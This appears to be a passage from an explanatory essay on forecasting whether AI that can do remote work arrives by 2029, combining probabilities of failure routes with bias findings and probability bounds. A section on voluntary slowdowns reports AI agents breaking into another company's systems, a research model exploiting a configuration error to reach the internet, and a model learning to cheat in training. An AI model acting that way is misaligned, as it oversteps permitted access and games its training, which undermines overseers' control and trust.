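Unpacking can even reduce an estimate. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from disease. Support theory predicts the opposite. Sloman and colleagues suggested that a list narrows people's attention to the examples on it. If people would have thought of those examples anyway, such as cancer and heart attacks, the estimate stays the same. Unusual examples lower the estimate if they seem unlikely and raise it if they seem likely.

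Hadjichristidis and colleagues found the same pattern in estimates of time. They showed 152 students at the University of Trento a dictionary entry and asked how long they would need to format a plain copy to match. In the question, they mentioned adding italics and boldface, which is quick, to one group and inserting special phonetic characters, which is slow, to another. They mentioned neither to a third group. The first group gave shorter estimates than the other two, though all three saw the same document. In a further study, mentioning typical steps made no difference.

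A forecaster should be careful with exotic entries. If she asks a colleague how likely it is that AI will be late "because of a solar storm, a coup or anything else", the answer may be lower than if she had asked only how likely it is to be late. The ordinary causes, such as a research problem that takes longer than expected, should come first on the list and have entries of their own.

### Long lists of small routes

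Some causes already get too much attention. In research that Slovic and colleagues summarize, students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They put homicide far above diabetes, although diabetes killed about twice as many people. The researchers attribute much of this to availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two newspapers they examined ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The estimates correlated closely with newspaper coverage, though the researchers caution that public opinion may also influence newspapers.

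A war over Taiwan comes to mind more easily than an insurance company's struggle to connect AI to its old claims software. The forecaster may therefore overrate the war relative to the software problem, even if she words both entries carefully.

Errors about rare causes matter most when there are many such causes. The ten rarest causes in the study together killed about 200 people a year, but the participants' estimates for those ten add up to about 1,800. Each estimate was off by a few hundred deaths at most, which is small compared with the tens of thousands who died in road accidents, but the total was about nine times the actual number.

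The same thing can happen to a list of failure routes. Suppose 20 mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 2%, for a 40% chance of failure. A forecaster who thinks of 5% as "unlikely, but it could happen" gives each route 5%, for a total of 100%. She has made the event look impossible without giving any route a number that most people would dispute. If the routes are independent instead, the error is smaller but still large: the probability of failure rises from 33% to 64%.

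This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. That fallacy makes success look improbable by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, each slightly underestimated, while here the small errors are in the probabilities of failure. People can make the reverse mistake without arithmetic, by saying that AI could be late in a great many ways and letting the listener feel that one of them must happen. A long list can still be right, since twenty mutually exclusive routes that each deserve 5% do rule out success. The argument goes wrong only if the entries are too high, which is hard to notice when there are twenty small ones.

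The number of entries on the list can itself affect the probability people give to lateness. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for all the possibilities they are shown. They suggest that people start by treating every possibility as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. If the possibilities were "on time" and "late", equal shares would give lateness 50%. If "late" were split into seven mutually exclusive kinds, its total would rise to 87.5%.

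A later paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, models a judgment as a blend of a person's support for an event and a starting assumption of this kind. A simple version shows how large the effect could be. Let p be the probability of failure that the forecaster's evidence supports, w the weight she gives to equal shares, n the number of possibilities on the page, and k the number of those that are failures:

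judged probability of failure = (1 − w) × p + w × k/n

If p is 40% and w is a quarter, she will put failure at 42.5% when the page shows two possibilities and at about 52% when it shows eight. On a list like hers, equal shares would push a small entry such as war upwards and a large one such as missing capabilities downwards. Splitting an entry also raises it. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of the car diagram more important when it appeared as two branches.

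It therefore helps to keep the list short and its entries roughly equal in probability. A forecaster who lists a 1% route separately may give it 3%, so it's safer to include very small routes in a larger entry or in the residual. The forecaster's list is reasonable by this standard, with seven entries, the largest less than four times as likely as the smallest.

No way of dividing the possibilities is neutral, though. She could reduce the pull towards failure by dividing success too, for example into arrival by the end of 2028 and arrival during 2029. But if she adjusts the number of entries until equal shares would give success 60%, the list only repeats her headline forecast.

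A better safeguard is to divide the same failure in two different ways, on different days, and compare the totals. Her first list goes by cause. The second could go by what is still missing on the last day of 2029:

- AI can't do nearly all remote work
- AI can do it, but costs more than human workers
- AI can do it at that price, but employers can't buy it and put it to use

Her claim is false exactly when one of these three holds, and no two can hold together. The list needs no "other" entry, because even a cause that nobody has imagined would have to make the event late in one of these ways. She may still forget unknown causes when she estimates the first entry, but they can no longer fall outside the list.

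Suppose the second list gives a total of 45% and the first, after she has made its entries exclusive, gives 60%. She should ask whether the first list includes a cause she had forgotten. If it does, the 45% is probably too low. If she already knew every cause on it, part of the extra 15 points probably comes from the number of entries, and she would do better to keep both totals as a range than to pick one.

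## Putting a probability on each route

The invented forecaster has listed seven ways her event could fail to happen by the end of 2029, but the percentages are still her first guesses. Each blocking probability multiplies the probability that the cause occurs by the probability that, if it does, it pushes the event past the deadline. Most of the causes on her list would delay AI rather than prevent it, so the second probability depends on how long before the deadline the event would otherwise have happened.

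### What a one-year delay does

Suppose that, without any disruption, AI that meets her definition is equally likely to go on sale at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. Three of those four years come before her deadline, so it has a 75% chance of being on time. The other 25% is the probability of the first entry on her list, a missing capability. That entry has no separate cause and delay, because in that case the research itself takes too long.

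Now suppose a shortage of chips or electricity costs developers a year. The four years become 2028 to 2031, only two of them come before the deadline, and the chance of being on time falls to 50%. AI that was due in 2027 or 2028 still makes it, while AI that was due in 2029 doesn't. The delay therefore removes a third of the on-time cases. If she thinks such a shortage has a 45% chance of happening, then

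blocking probability = 45% × 1/3 = 15%

This entry, for training inputs running short, could mean an almost even chance of losing a year, though it looked like a mild worry on her list.

The same 45% gives very different results with other deadlines or a shorter delay.

| Deadline | On time without a disruption | Blocking probability, one-year delay | Blocking probability, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
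| End of 2028 | 50% | 22.5% | 5.6% |
| End of 2029 | 75% | 15% | 3.8% |
| End of 2030 | 100% | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| End of 2031 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros appear only because the example sets a last possible date for AI to arrive if nothing disrupts it. Real forecasts have long tails, so any delay at least slightly lowers the probability that AI arrives by the forecast date.

The example also assumes that the shortage starts before the AI could arrive, since a shortage can't delay a product already on sale. If the shortage is equally likely to start at any time from 2027 to 2029, it has on average a five-in-six chance of starting before an arrival due in 2029. The blocking probability is then 45% × 1/3 × 5/6 = 12.5%. The correction is small here, but it is larger for causes likely to come late.

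### Slowdowns by choice

On her list, a legal or voluntary slowdown has a 15% probability. In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic both stopped some of their training for safety reasons, which answers the first question for voluntary slowdowns. The second question is how much time the companies lost.

OpenAI first paused training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued. The largest planned run did not start until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also acknowledges delays to parts of the development and release of Astra,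 the company's most advanced model. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days and training restarted on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed with internet access barred.

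Anthropic interrupted its work more often. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training in February because a model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, for about a month. After its own security incidents came to light in July, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks. It then postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that smaller research projects will continue and make up some of the lost time. He may extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

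OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Anthropic's stoppages total a little over three months, if "several weeks" means four and the April freeze counts in full. Both totals count partial stops as complete ones, so they probably overstate the delay. But OpenAI's total leaves out the extra weeks its largest run was delayed.

A shelved product gives another measure of delay. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that customers had been expecting GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, nearly two months after dropping the earlier version. Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than they had expected, and they may have received a better model.

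Releases soon after a pause don't show that the pause didn't slow development. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the summer's events, makes this point about Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which it says had probably finished training well before its release. Any time lost in training would show up in later models.

Some losses also continue after training restarts, because monitoring uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much as the work it monitors. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *AI scaling*, a data page from the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate, capacity takes about ten weeks to grow by 20%. The delay from monitoring is probably shorter than that because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs.

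Three months is therefore a reasonable, slightly high estimate of the delay from voluntary slowdowns in 2026. Its effect on the 2029 forecast depends on whether the forecaster expects that delay once or every year. If she is certain of a single three-month delay, a twelfth of the on-time cases miss the deadline, and the blocking probability is about 8%. If developers lose three months every year, work planned for 27 months takes 36, so AI that was due in the last nine months before the deadline misses it. That is a quarter of the on-time cases, which makes the blocking probability 25%. Her estimate of 15% lies between the two.

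She also has to check where her undisrupted dates came from. If she extrapolated them from a trend in AI progress that runs through 2026, the trend already includes that year's pauses. She should then count only slowdowns beyond the 2026 rate, or she will count the same lost weeks twice.

Legal slowdowns could last longer, but they are less certain to happen. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes Amodei's proposal for a 60- to 90-day pause before a company may use a new model to develop the next. If her event is three such steps away, the pauses add six to nine months and remove between a sixth and a quarter of the on-time cases. If Congress has a 20% chance of passing the rule soon enough to affect every step, the blocking probability is about 3% to 5%. The political response so far is a reason to be cautious about going higher. Eleven weeks after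 Amodei's first call for oversight, there were no new laws, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Those limits might never affect her event, which only requires AI that can do what remote workers do. A developer's refusal to sell its AI is a bigger threat to her forecast. Ya Libnan also relays a report that many employees at both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If a developer builds the AI in 2028 but keeps it in-house past 2029, her claim will be false, and nobody can say how long such a delay would typically last.

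### Power, chips, data and money

A shortage of training inputs makes the next model smaller than planned but rarely stops work on a particular day, so the forecaster needs a way to estimate how much delay the missing computing power causes.

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible limits on the largest training runs. The computing power used in these runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At this pace, a company with only a quarter of the computing power it planned for is a year behind, and one with half is six months behind. The last column below converts the low end of each range into a delay in the same way.

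| Limit | Largest run in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 | Time behind the trend at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 500 to 15,000 | 26 months |
| Power, drawn from several regions | 1,000 to 100,000 | 20 months |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 | 6 months |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million | 10 months |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million | None |

Latency here means the minimum time that each step of training takes, however many chips share the work. Even the low end of the limit it sets is far above the trend, so latency can't plausibly block an event by 2029. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

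The delays in the table can't be added together, because only the tightest limit matters. If power allows a run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's and chips allow one 5,000 times the size, the company is 20 months behind, not 26. A forecaster who gives power, chips and data separate blocking probabilities, and then treats them as separate setbacks, will make this mistake without noticing.

The low ends are cautious estimates with no probabilities attached, so she can't learn from them how likely a shortage is. They also cover only training, while her event requires enough chips to run the AI for any employer who wants it. But better algorithms could make up for some of the missing computing power. If she thinks a shortage would cause a 20-month delay instead of a one-year delay, it removes five-ninths of the on-time cases, and a 27% chance of a shortage is enough to justify her 15%.

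Power remained the main physical concern in later analyses. An April 2025 paper from the institute projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, a news report on the paper, identifies power as the likely obstacle and says companies can probably get the chips and the capital. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates the capacity of all AI data centers in the United States at 5 gigawatts, a little over half of what that one machine would need. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from the same year, still considers growth on trend feasible to 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend, along with a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and the automation of AI research, which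 could speed up progress. The 2.6-fold growth in capacity reported in November 2026 shows that the expansion had not stopped by then, though it isn't directly comparable with fourfold growth in the largest training runs.

Epoch AI estimated that building power plants takes three to five years from the decision to expand. A company that decides in December 2026 would get its electricity between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031, so the AI she expects by her deadline has to run mostly on power that exists or is already on its way. If a serious shortage appears in 2028, new plants can't fix it in time. The long construction time makes a shortage more likely to block her event if one occurs, but it doesn't make a shortage more likely, and developers may already have secured all the power they need.

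The risk from a fall in funding depends on when it would start to affect developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after postponing its own listing until the next year. Money in the bank gives a developer time to outlast a slump. But Anthropic's $81.3 billion would pay for only about two-fifths of the supercomputer projected for 2030, so a developer that needs a machine of that size also needs investors to keep investing.

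Her 10% for funding would fit a 30% chance of a slump that causes a year's delay. If she thinks half of all slumps would come too late to matter, because developers would already have spent the money on data centers, she needs a 60% chance of a slump to keep the 10%. She may find that too high, in which case she should lower the 10%.

### Rare shocks

80,000 Hours (2025), a career advice group, lists a global recession, another pandemic and a great-power war among the events that could stall AI progress. The sceptical 2043 forecast includes probabilities for similar shocks. A forecaster without a view on world politics can start from a base rate, meaning how often such events have happened.

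People often state base rates per decade, while her deadline is only about three years away. If the chance of a shock stays the same from year to year, the conversion is:

chance in three years = 1 − (1 − chance per decade)^(3/10)

The formula converts the chance of a decade without the shock into the chance of three years without it. If a war has a 20% chance per decade, an invented figure, it has a 6.5% chance of starting in the next three years. Simply multiplying 20% by three-tenths gives 6%, which is close enough. This shortcut gives too low a figure for common events. A recession with a 70% chance per decade has a 30% chance in three years, not 21%, because a decade with two recessions counts only once in the per-decade figure.

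That 6.5% is the probability of the war, and the forecaster still has to check whether the delay would make AI late. Suppose a war would interrupt the supply of chips and delay AI by two years. AI that was due in 2027 would still be on time, so the war can block only arrivals due in 2028 or 2029, which are two-thirds of the on-time cases. The war also has to start before the AI goes on sale. If it starts at a random time within the three years, it has on average a two-in-three chance of starting before one of those arrivals. The blocking probability is therefore 6.5% × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 3%.

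She gave 7% to war or a supply shock, slightly more than the probability of the war itself. Working backwards from 7% gives about a 16% chance of a two-year shock before 2030, or 44% per decade. She might defend that because her entry also covers other supply shocks, such as an earthquake at a chip factory or an export ban, and because she may think the present is more dangerous than the average decade. But if 7% was just her guess at the probability of a war, she answered only the first of the two questions.

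The choice of events to count can matter more than the formula. Wars that involve a great power are more common than wars that stop the supply of advanced chips, so the base rate of great-power wars overstates the risk to the chip supply. A forecaster could use the broader rate and give each war a smaller chance of causing a long delay, or use the narrower rate and give each war a larger chance. Assuming that every great-power war causes a long delay would count many wars that didn't affect the chip supply.

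### Saying what else is assumed

Two careful people can give the same route different probabilities because they imagine different things happening elsewhere. Suppose the forecaster thinks a fall in funding has a 7% chance of blocking the event if research stays on schedule and a 19% chance if research stalls, because investors dislike disappointing results. If she gives a stall a 25% chance, her overall figure is 0.75 × 7% + 0.25 × 19% = 10%. But she might write 7% if she has just read about an impressive new model, or 19% after a week of bad news about AI. Each figure is reasonable for one of the two cases, but the probability on her list is meant to cover both.

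In the 19% case, research alone would have made the event late. She still counts the fall in funding, because she lets her routes overlap. Likewise, the 15% for a one-year shortage is the chance of a shortage long enough to delay a product that was otherwise on time, and it includes futures in which the research would have been late anyway.

The shortage turns an on-time result into a late one in 11.25% of futures, which is 45% of the 25 points by which a one-year delay lowers the chance of being on time. Subtracting that from her original 75% leaves a 63.75% chance of being on time. Subtracting 15 points instead gives 60%, which is too low because it counts some late research twice.

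A short note beside each entry would prevent most of this confusion. For funding, she could write, "30% chance of a slump before 2030 that delays developers by a year, averaged over good and bad research results, with no war." From the last two words, she would see that she left out slumps that follow a war, which she should include under her rule for overlapping routes.

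## Comparing the combined routes with the headline probability

The invented forecaster's seven blocking probabilities add up to 97%, while her 60% headline leaves only 40% for failure. Both can be right, but only if the routes overlap a great deal, so that two or three of them typically block the event in the same future. Her list gives the size of each route and doesn't record how often they coincide. This is what the seven numbers imply under different assumptions about that:

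| Assumption about the routes | Probability that the event happens by the deadline |
|---|---|
| None | Between 3% and 75% |
| No two ever block in the same future | 3% |
| They are independent | 34.7% |
| She judges each one given that no earlier one has blocked | Depends on her new answers |

### Assuming nothing about overlap

In 100 equally likely futures, a missing capability blocks the event in 25, so the event can happen on time in at most 75. It happens on time in all 75 if the other six routes block it only in futures where a capability is also missing. If no two routes block the event in the same future, the seven routes together block it in 97 futures, and it happens on time in the other 3.

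For any list of routes, the same reasoning gives

largest blocking probability ≤ P(at least one route blocks) ≤ sum of the blocking probabilities

with 100% as the upper limit if the sum is larger than that. These limits are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, trace them to George Boole's *Laws of Thought* of 1854 and credit Maurice Fréchet with showing that they are the best possible. Nobody can narrow them without knowing something more about the routes.

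The 75% holds even if her list is incomplete, because a forgotten cause can't reduce the number of futures, 25, in which a capability is missing. A headline of 80% would therefore contradict her list. The 3% depends on the list being complete, so it is only as reliable as her 10% estimate for "anything else".

If she had published only the total and the number of routes, the test would be weaker. At most seven routes can occur together, so the probability that the event fails must be at least a seventh of 97%, or about 14%. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017) shows that this is the best lower limit available from a total alone. The test would then accept any headline probability up to 86%.

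"And" statements have matching bounds. The probability that two routes both block is at most the smaller of their two probabilities, and at least their sum minus 100% (or zero, if that is negative). The probability that war (7%) and a fall in funding (10%) coincide is therefore between 0% and 7%. People who prefer to list the steps that must all succeed can use the "and" bounds directly. If seven steps have success probabilities of 75%, 85%, 90%, 85%, 93%, 85% and 90%, the probability that all succeed is between 3% and 75%, as before.

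### Exclusive routes and independent routes

If the routes are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add and the headline probability has to be exactly 3%. A critic who totals the forecaster's list and says her forecast should be 3% is assuming this, perhaps without noticing. The assumption is wrong for her list, because she chose to let her routes overlap.

If the routes are independent, the probabilities of avoiding them multiply:

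P(on time) = 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.93 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.347

Each route can remove only futures that are still on time, so a shortage of training inputs removes about 11 in 100 instead of 15, and later routes have fewer left to remove. The routes' separate blocking probabilities add up to 97 percentage points, but their combined probability of causing failure is 65.3%.

Treating the routes as independent therefore supports a forecast of about 35%, well below her 60% and well above the critic's 3%. Independence is itself a strong claim about the world, so this figure is not neutral. A war would probably frighten investors, so war and a fall in funding should coincide more often than independent routes would, which raises the chance of being on time. Other pairs may coincide less often, which lowers it. A legal slowdown, for example, is probably less common in futures where research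 has stalled.

The product rule also works backwards, from a headline to the size of the routes it can accommodate. *Approximate Evaluation Method for the Probability of the Union of Independent Events* (2025) gives the formula for n devices that fail independently, each with probability p: at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to the failure a headline allows, and solving for p, gives

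p = 1 − headline^(1/n)

| Headline | 5 independent routes | 7 independent routes | 10 independent routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 2.2% |

If the headline probability is 60% and the seven routes to failure are independent, their probabilities should average about 7.0%. Her estimates average 13.9%, about twice that, which would fit a headline probability in the mid-thirties.

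The table assumes that all the routes have the same probability. If the probabilities differ, their average must be slightly lower to give the same combined result. Suppose she keeps her 25% for a missing capability, which leaves 75 of every 100 futures. To end at 60%, the other six routes can remove only a fifth of those 75, so they can average no more than 3.7%. On her list, they average 12%.

The allowance for each route shrinks from left to right only because the same overall chance of failure is spread across more routes. Ten routes at 5% each give about the same overall chance of failure as five at 9.7% each.

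### The chain rule

She can avoid assuming independence by changing the question. Instead of asking how likely each route is overall, she goes down the list and asks how likely it is to block the event if none of the routes above it does. The answers multiply:

P(on time) = P(no 1st block) × P(no 2nd block | no 1st block) × P(no 3rd block | no 1st or 2nd block) × …

This is the chain rule, and it is exact however the routes are related. If they are independent, it reduces to the simple product. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten rules that any consistent forecaster must satisfy, including two-step and three-step versions of the chain rule and the Boole–Fréchet bounds.

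Some of her answers follow from what she has already said. Her probability of a fall in funding drops to 7%, her figure for futures where research stays on schedule. Of the 7 futures with a war, 4 also have a fall in funding, so war adds little risk once funding has held up. Suppose she puts war at 3%, raises the slowdown to 17% because a slowdown is more likely when research goes well, and leaves the other entries unchanged.

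| Failure route | Overall | If nothing above it blocks | Still on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | 25% | 25% | 75.0% |
| Training inputs | 15% | 15% | 63.8% |
| Funding | 10% | 7% | 59.3% |
| Slowdown | 15% | 17% | 49.2% |
| War or supply shock | 7% | 3% | 47.7% |
| Lag before use | 15% | 15% | 40.6% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% | 36.5% |

The result is 36.5%, barely above the figure for independent routes. Two of her adjustments raised it and one lowered it. The running probability falls below her headline of 60% by the third row, with four routes left to include.

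She could have taken the routes in any order. If her answers were consistent, the final figure would be the same, although the individual answers would differ. If war came first, for instance, it would get its full 7%, and funding would get less. It makes sense to start with the routes she finds easiest to judge on their own.

The usual mistake is to forget the condition and copy the overall figures into the third column, so that she assumes independence again without realising it. She can also condition on too much. "No earlier block" means only that none of the earlier routes was enough to make the event late. It still includes futures with a recession, a short chip shortage and a six-week training pause. If she pictures a world where everything has gone smoothly, her later answers will be too low.

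### How many routes block at once

The forecaster may find seven conditional questions too many. A single division gives her most of the same information:

average number of routes that block when the event fails = sum of the blocking probabilities ÷ (1 − headline)

Across 100 futures, her route probabilities imply 97 blocks in total. Her headline probability implies that the event fails in 40 of those futures. Every block must fall in one of those 40, so the average is 0.97 ÷ 0.40 = 2.4 blocks per failure. If the routes were independent, the same 97 blocks would be spread over about 65 failures, an average of 1.5 per failure.

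Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, use this relation to estimate how often an electricity grid fails when any of thousands of faults would count as a failure. They expect that in many applications the events rarely happen together, which keeps the average close to one. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which a common cause sets off all the events at once and they almost never happen otherwise.

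If the list is complete, the average number of causes per failure can't be below one, because every failure needs at least one cause. If someone gives a 60% headline and routes that total only 30%, dividing 30 by the 40% chance of failure gives 0.75, and at least 10 points of failure have no cause on the list. Her event must fail in at least the 25 futures with a missing capability, so her average also can't exceed 97 ÷ 25, or about 3.9. Her average of 2.4 is well inside these limits.

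Different patterns can have the same average, though. The table sorts 100 possible futures by how many routes block the early date, first for independent routes and then for two of the many patterns that fit both her list and her headline probability.

| Routes that block | Independent | 60% headline, overlap spread evenly | 60% headline, overlap concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 60 | 60 |
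| One | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Two | 19 | 23 | 0 |
| Three or more | 6 | 17 | 10 |

In the even pattern, no failure has a single cause. Whenever a legal slowdown makes the AI late, something else would have made it late anyway. In the concentrated pattern, most failures have one cause, but in 10 futures at least six of the seven routes block the event, and in 7 of those all seven do. A war would then block the event only in futures where every other route also blocked it, including the routes that have nothing to do with war.

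Neither pattern is impossible, and there are milder mixtures of the two. But she can now ask herself something concrete. When she pictures the AI arriving late, does she usually picture one thing that went wrong, or at least two that would each have been enough? If it is usually one, and she doesn't believe in a 10% chance of near-total breakdown, her list and her headline don't describe the same future. (How strongly a shared cause could tie the routes together is a separate calculation.)

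Another possible defence of the 60% is that developers could absorb any one of these setbacks and would miss the deadline only if two occurred. That may be a sensible view of AI development, but the entries would then no longer be blocking probabilities, since one blocking route is enough by definition. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, works out the highest possible probability that at least k out of n events happen. For at least two of the forecaster's seven routes, that maximum is half the sum of their probabilities, or 48.5%, and under independence the probability is about 25%. If the forecaster meant that a failure takes two setbacks, her list would support a headline of about 75% under independence, and 60% would look cautious. She should settle whether failure takes one setback or two before she considers overlap, because it makes a bigger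 difference.

### Adding what she knows about pairs

Between the two extremes of knowing nothing about overlap and knowing everything, she may have a view on some pairs of routes. In fact, her earlier answers have already fixed three:

- A fall in funding blocks the event in 19% of the futures where research stalls, so funding and a missing capability both block in 19% of 25%, or 4.75% of all futures.
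- A shortage of training inputs is equally likely to block whether or not a capability is missing, so those two coincide in 15% of 25%, or 3.75%.
- War and a fall in funding coincide in 4%.

These overlaps lower the maximum combined probability of the routes. A missing capability accounts for 25 points. Funding adds only 5.25, because 4.75 of its 10 points are in futures already counted. Training inputs add at most 11.25, and war at most 3. The slowdown, the lag and "anything else" could still add their full 40. The maximum is therefore 84.5%, so her headline probability can't be below 15.5%.

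This is the Hunter–Worsley bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1976 and 1982. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) states the general version, which represents each route as a point and connects the points with lines that never form a closed loop. The bound is the sum of the routes' probabilities minus the overlap between each connected pair. The lines with the largest total overlap give the best bound. Loops are not allowed because we may subtract each new route's overlap with only one of the routes counted before it. Otherwise, a future in which three routes block could be subtracted too many times.

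The overlaps also lower the ceiling on her headline probability. A missing capability and a shortage of inputs together block 25 + 15 − 3.75 = 36.25% of futures, so her headline can't be above 63.75%. Her 60% is still below that limit, but it leaves only 3.75 points for futures blocked only by other routes. The other five routes have 57 points between them. The slowdown alone has 15, and at least 11.25 of those would have to fall in futures where one of the first two problems had already made the AI late. If slowdowns were independent of those problems, only about 5.4 points would fall there, and fewer still if governments act mainly when AI is advancing fast. The same constraint applies to the lag before use. Her headline is therefore consistent with everything she has said, but only if slowdowns happen mostly when there is little need for them.

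If she can estimate the overlap of all 21 pairs of routes, she can use the Bonferroni inequalities to bound the probability of failure. Adding up the routes' probabilities counts a future with two blocks twice, and subtracting the pairwise overlaps corrects that. But a future with three blocks contains three pairs, so it is counted three times and subtracted three times, which leaves it out of the total. The sum of the routes minus the sum of the pairs is therefore never more than the true probability of failure. Adding back the probability that all three routes block, for every set of three, restores those futures but overcounts any with four or more blocks, so the result is an upper limit.

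If each pair of her routes overlaps exactly as much as independent routes would, the 21 overlaps total 39.3%. The event then fails at least 97 − 39.3 = 57.7% of the time, so the headline probability can't exceed 42.3%. This rules out her 60% without any assumption about how three or more routes interact. For the lower limit, *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) shows that the best Hunter–Worsley bound links the most probable route to each of the others. Here that subtracts 25% of 72%, or 18 points, from the 97% total, so the event fails at most 79% of the time and the headline probability is at least 21%.

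Knowing how much the routes overlap three at a time narrows the range further. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) raises the lower Bonferroni limit by adding back a fraction of the triple overlaps, which is three-sevenths for seven routes. If every set of three routes also overlaps as independent routes would, the triple overlaps total 8.6%.

| What she specifies | Lowest headline | Highest headline |
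|---|---|---|
| The seven routes | 3% | 75% |
| The seven routes and the three overlaps above | 15.5% | 63.75% |
| The seven routes, with every pair overlapping as if independent | 21% | 42% |
| The same for every pair and every three | 34% | 39% |
| Full independence | 34.7% | 34.7% |

For a 60% headline to hold, the pairwise overlaps must total at least 74 points. The overlap is smallest when the 97 blocks are spread as evenly as possible over the 40 failures, with two blocks in 23 of them and three in the other 17. Two blocks make one pair and three make three, so the minimum is 23 + 51 = 74. (Yang and colleagues call the general version the Dawson–Sankoff bound.) If the routes were independent, the overlaps would total only 39 points. Her three known pairs overlap more than independent routes would, but they contribute only about 5.5 of the 35 extra points. The remaining 18 pairs would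 have to coincide, on average, nearly twice as often as they would by chance.

### Finding the exact range

These formulas are shortcuts, and for some combinations of overlaps they give a wider range than necessary. Linear programming gives the exact range by finding the largest and smallest values a quantity can take when all the conditions on it are simple sums. Kaski and colleagues credit Theodore Hailperin with applying it to this problem in 1965.

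Three of her routes are enough to show how the program works. A missing capability, funding and war can each either block the early date or not, which makes eight kinds of future. Their probabilities are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 100%. Each of her statements gives the sum of some of them. For example, the four kinds in which a capability is missing add up to 25%, and the two in which funding and war both block the date add up to 4%. The program then finds the highest and lowest possible probability of the kind in which nothing blocks it.

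The search can be done by hand here. War blocks in 7 of 100 futures, and funding also blocks in 4 of those, which leaves 3. We can't tell from her answers whether a capability is also missing in those 3. Together, the three routes block in 33.25% of futures if it never is and 30.25% if it always is. Her statements therefore establish only that the chance that none of the three blocks is between 66.75% and 69.75%.

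Seven routes give 128 kinds of future, which a computer handles instantly. Each extra route doubles the number, so 20 routes give more than a million. Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the exact range is NP-hard even when the overlaps involve only pairs of routes, so there is probably no method that stays fast for every long list. This doesn't matter with seven routes, but it's another small reason to keep the list short.

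The program also accepts statements that aren't about single routes, including if-then claims. *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019) gives an example in which A has a probability of 90%, "either not A, or B" has 80%, and "either not B, or C" has 40%. The probability of C must then be between 10% and 40%. If no set of probabilities satisfies all the conditions, the program reports that no solution exists, which means the forecaster has contradicted herself.

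### A list that contradicts its headline

Suppose a colleague of hers also gives the event a 60% chance, but counts each late future under a single cause. His entries are 20% for a missing capability, 15% for training inputs, 15% for a slowdown and 10% for the lag before use. Each looks more moderate than hers, and they total 60%, compared with her 97%.

His probabilities still can't all be right. His four routes to failure are mutually exclusive and add up to 60%, so the chance of failure is at least that high, but he also gives success a 60% chance. That assigns a total of 120% to five outcomes, at most one of which can happen. Paleka and colleagues give a simpler example with the same total, in which a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency.

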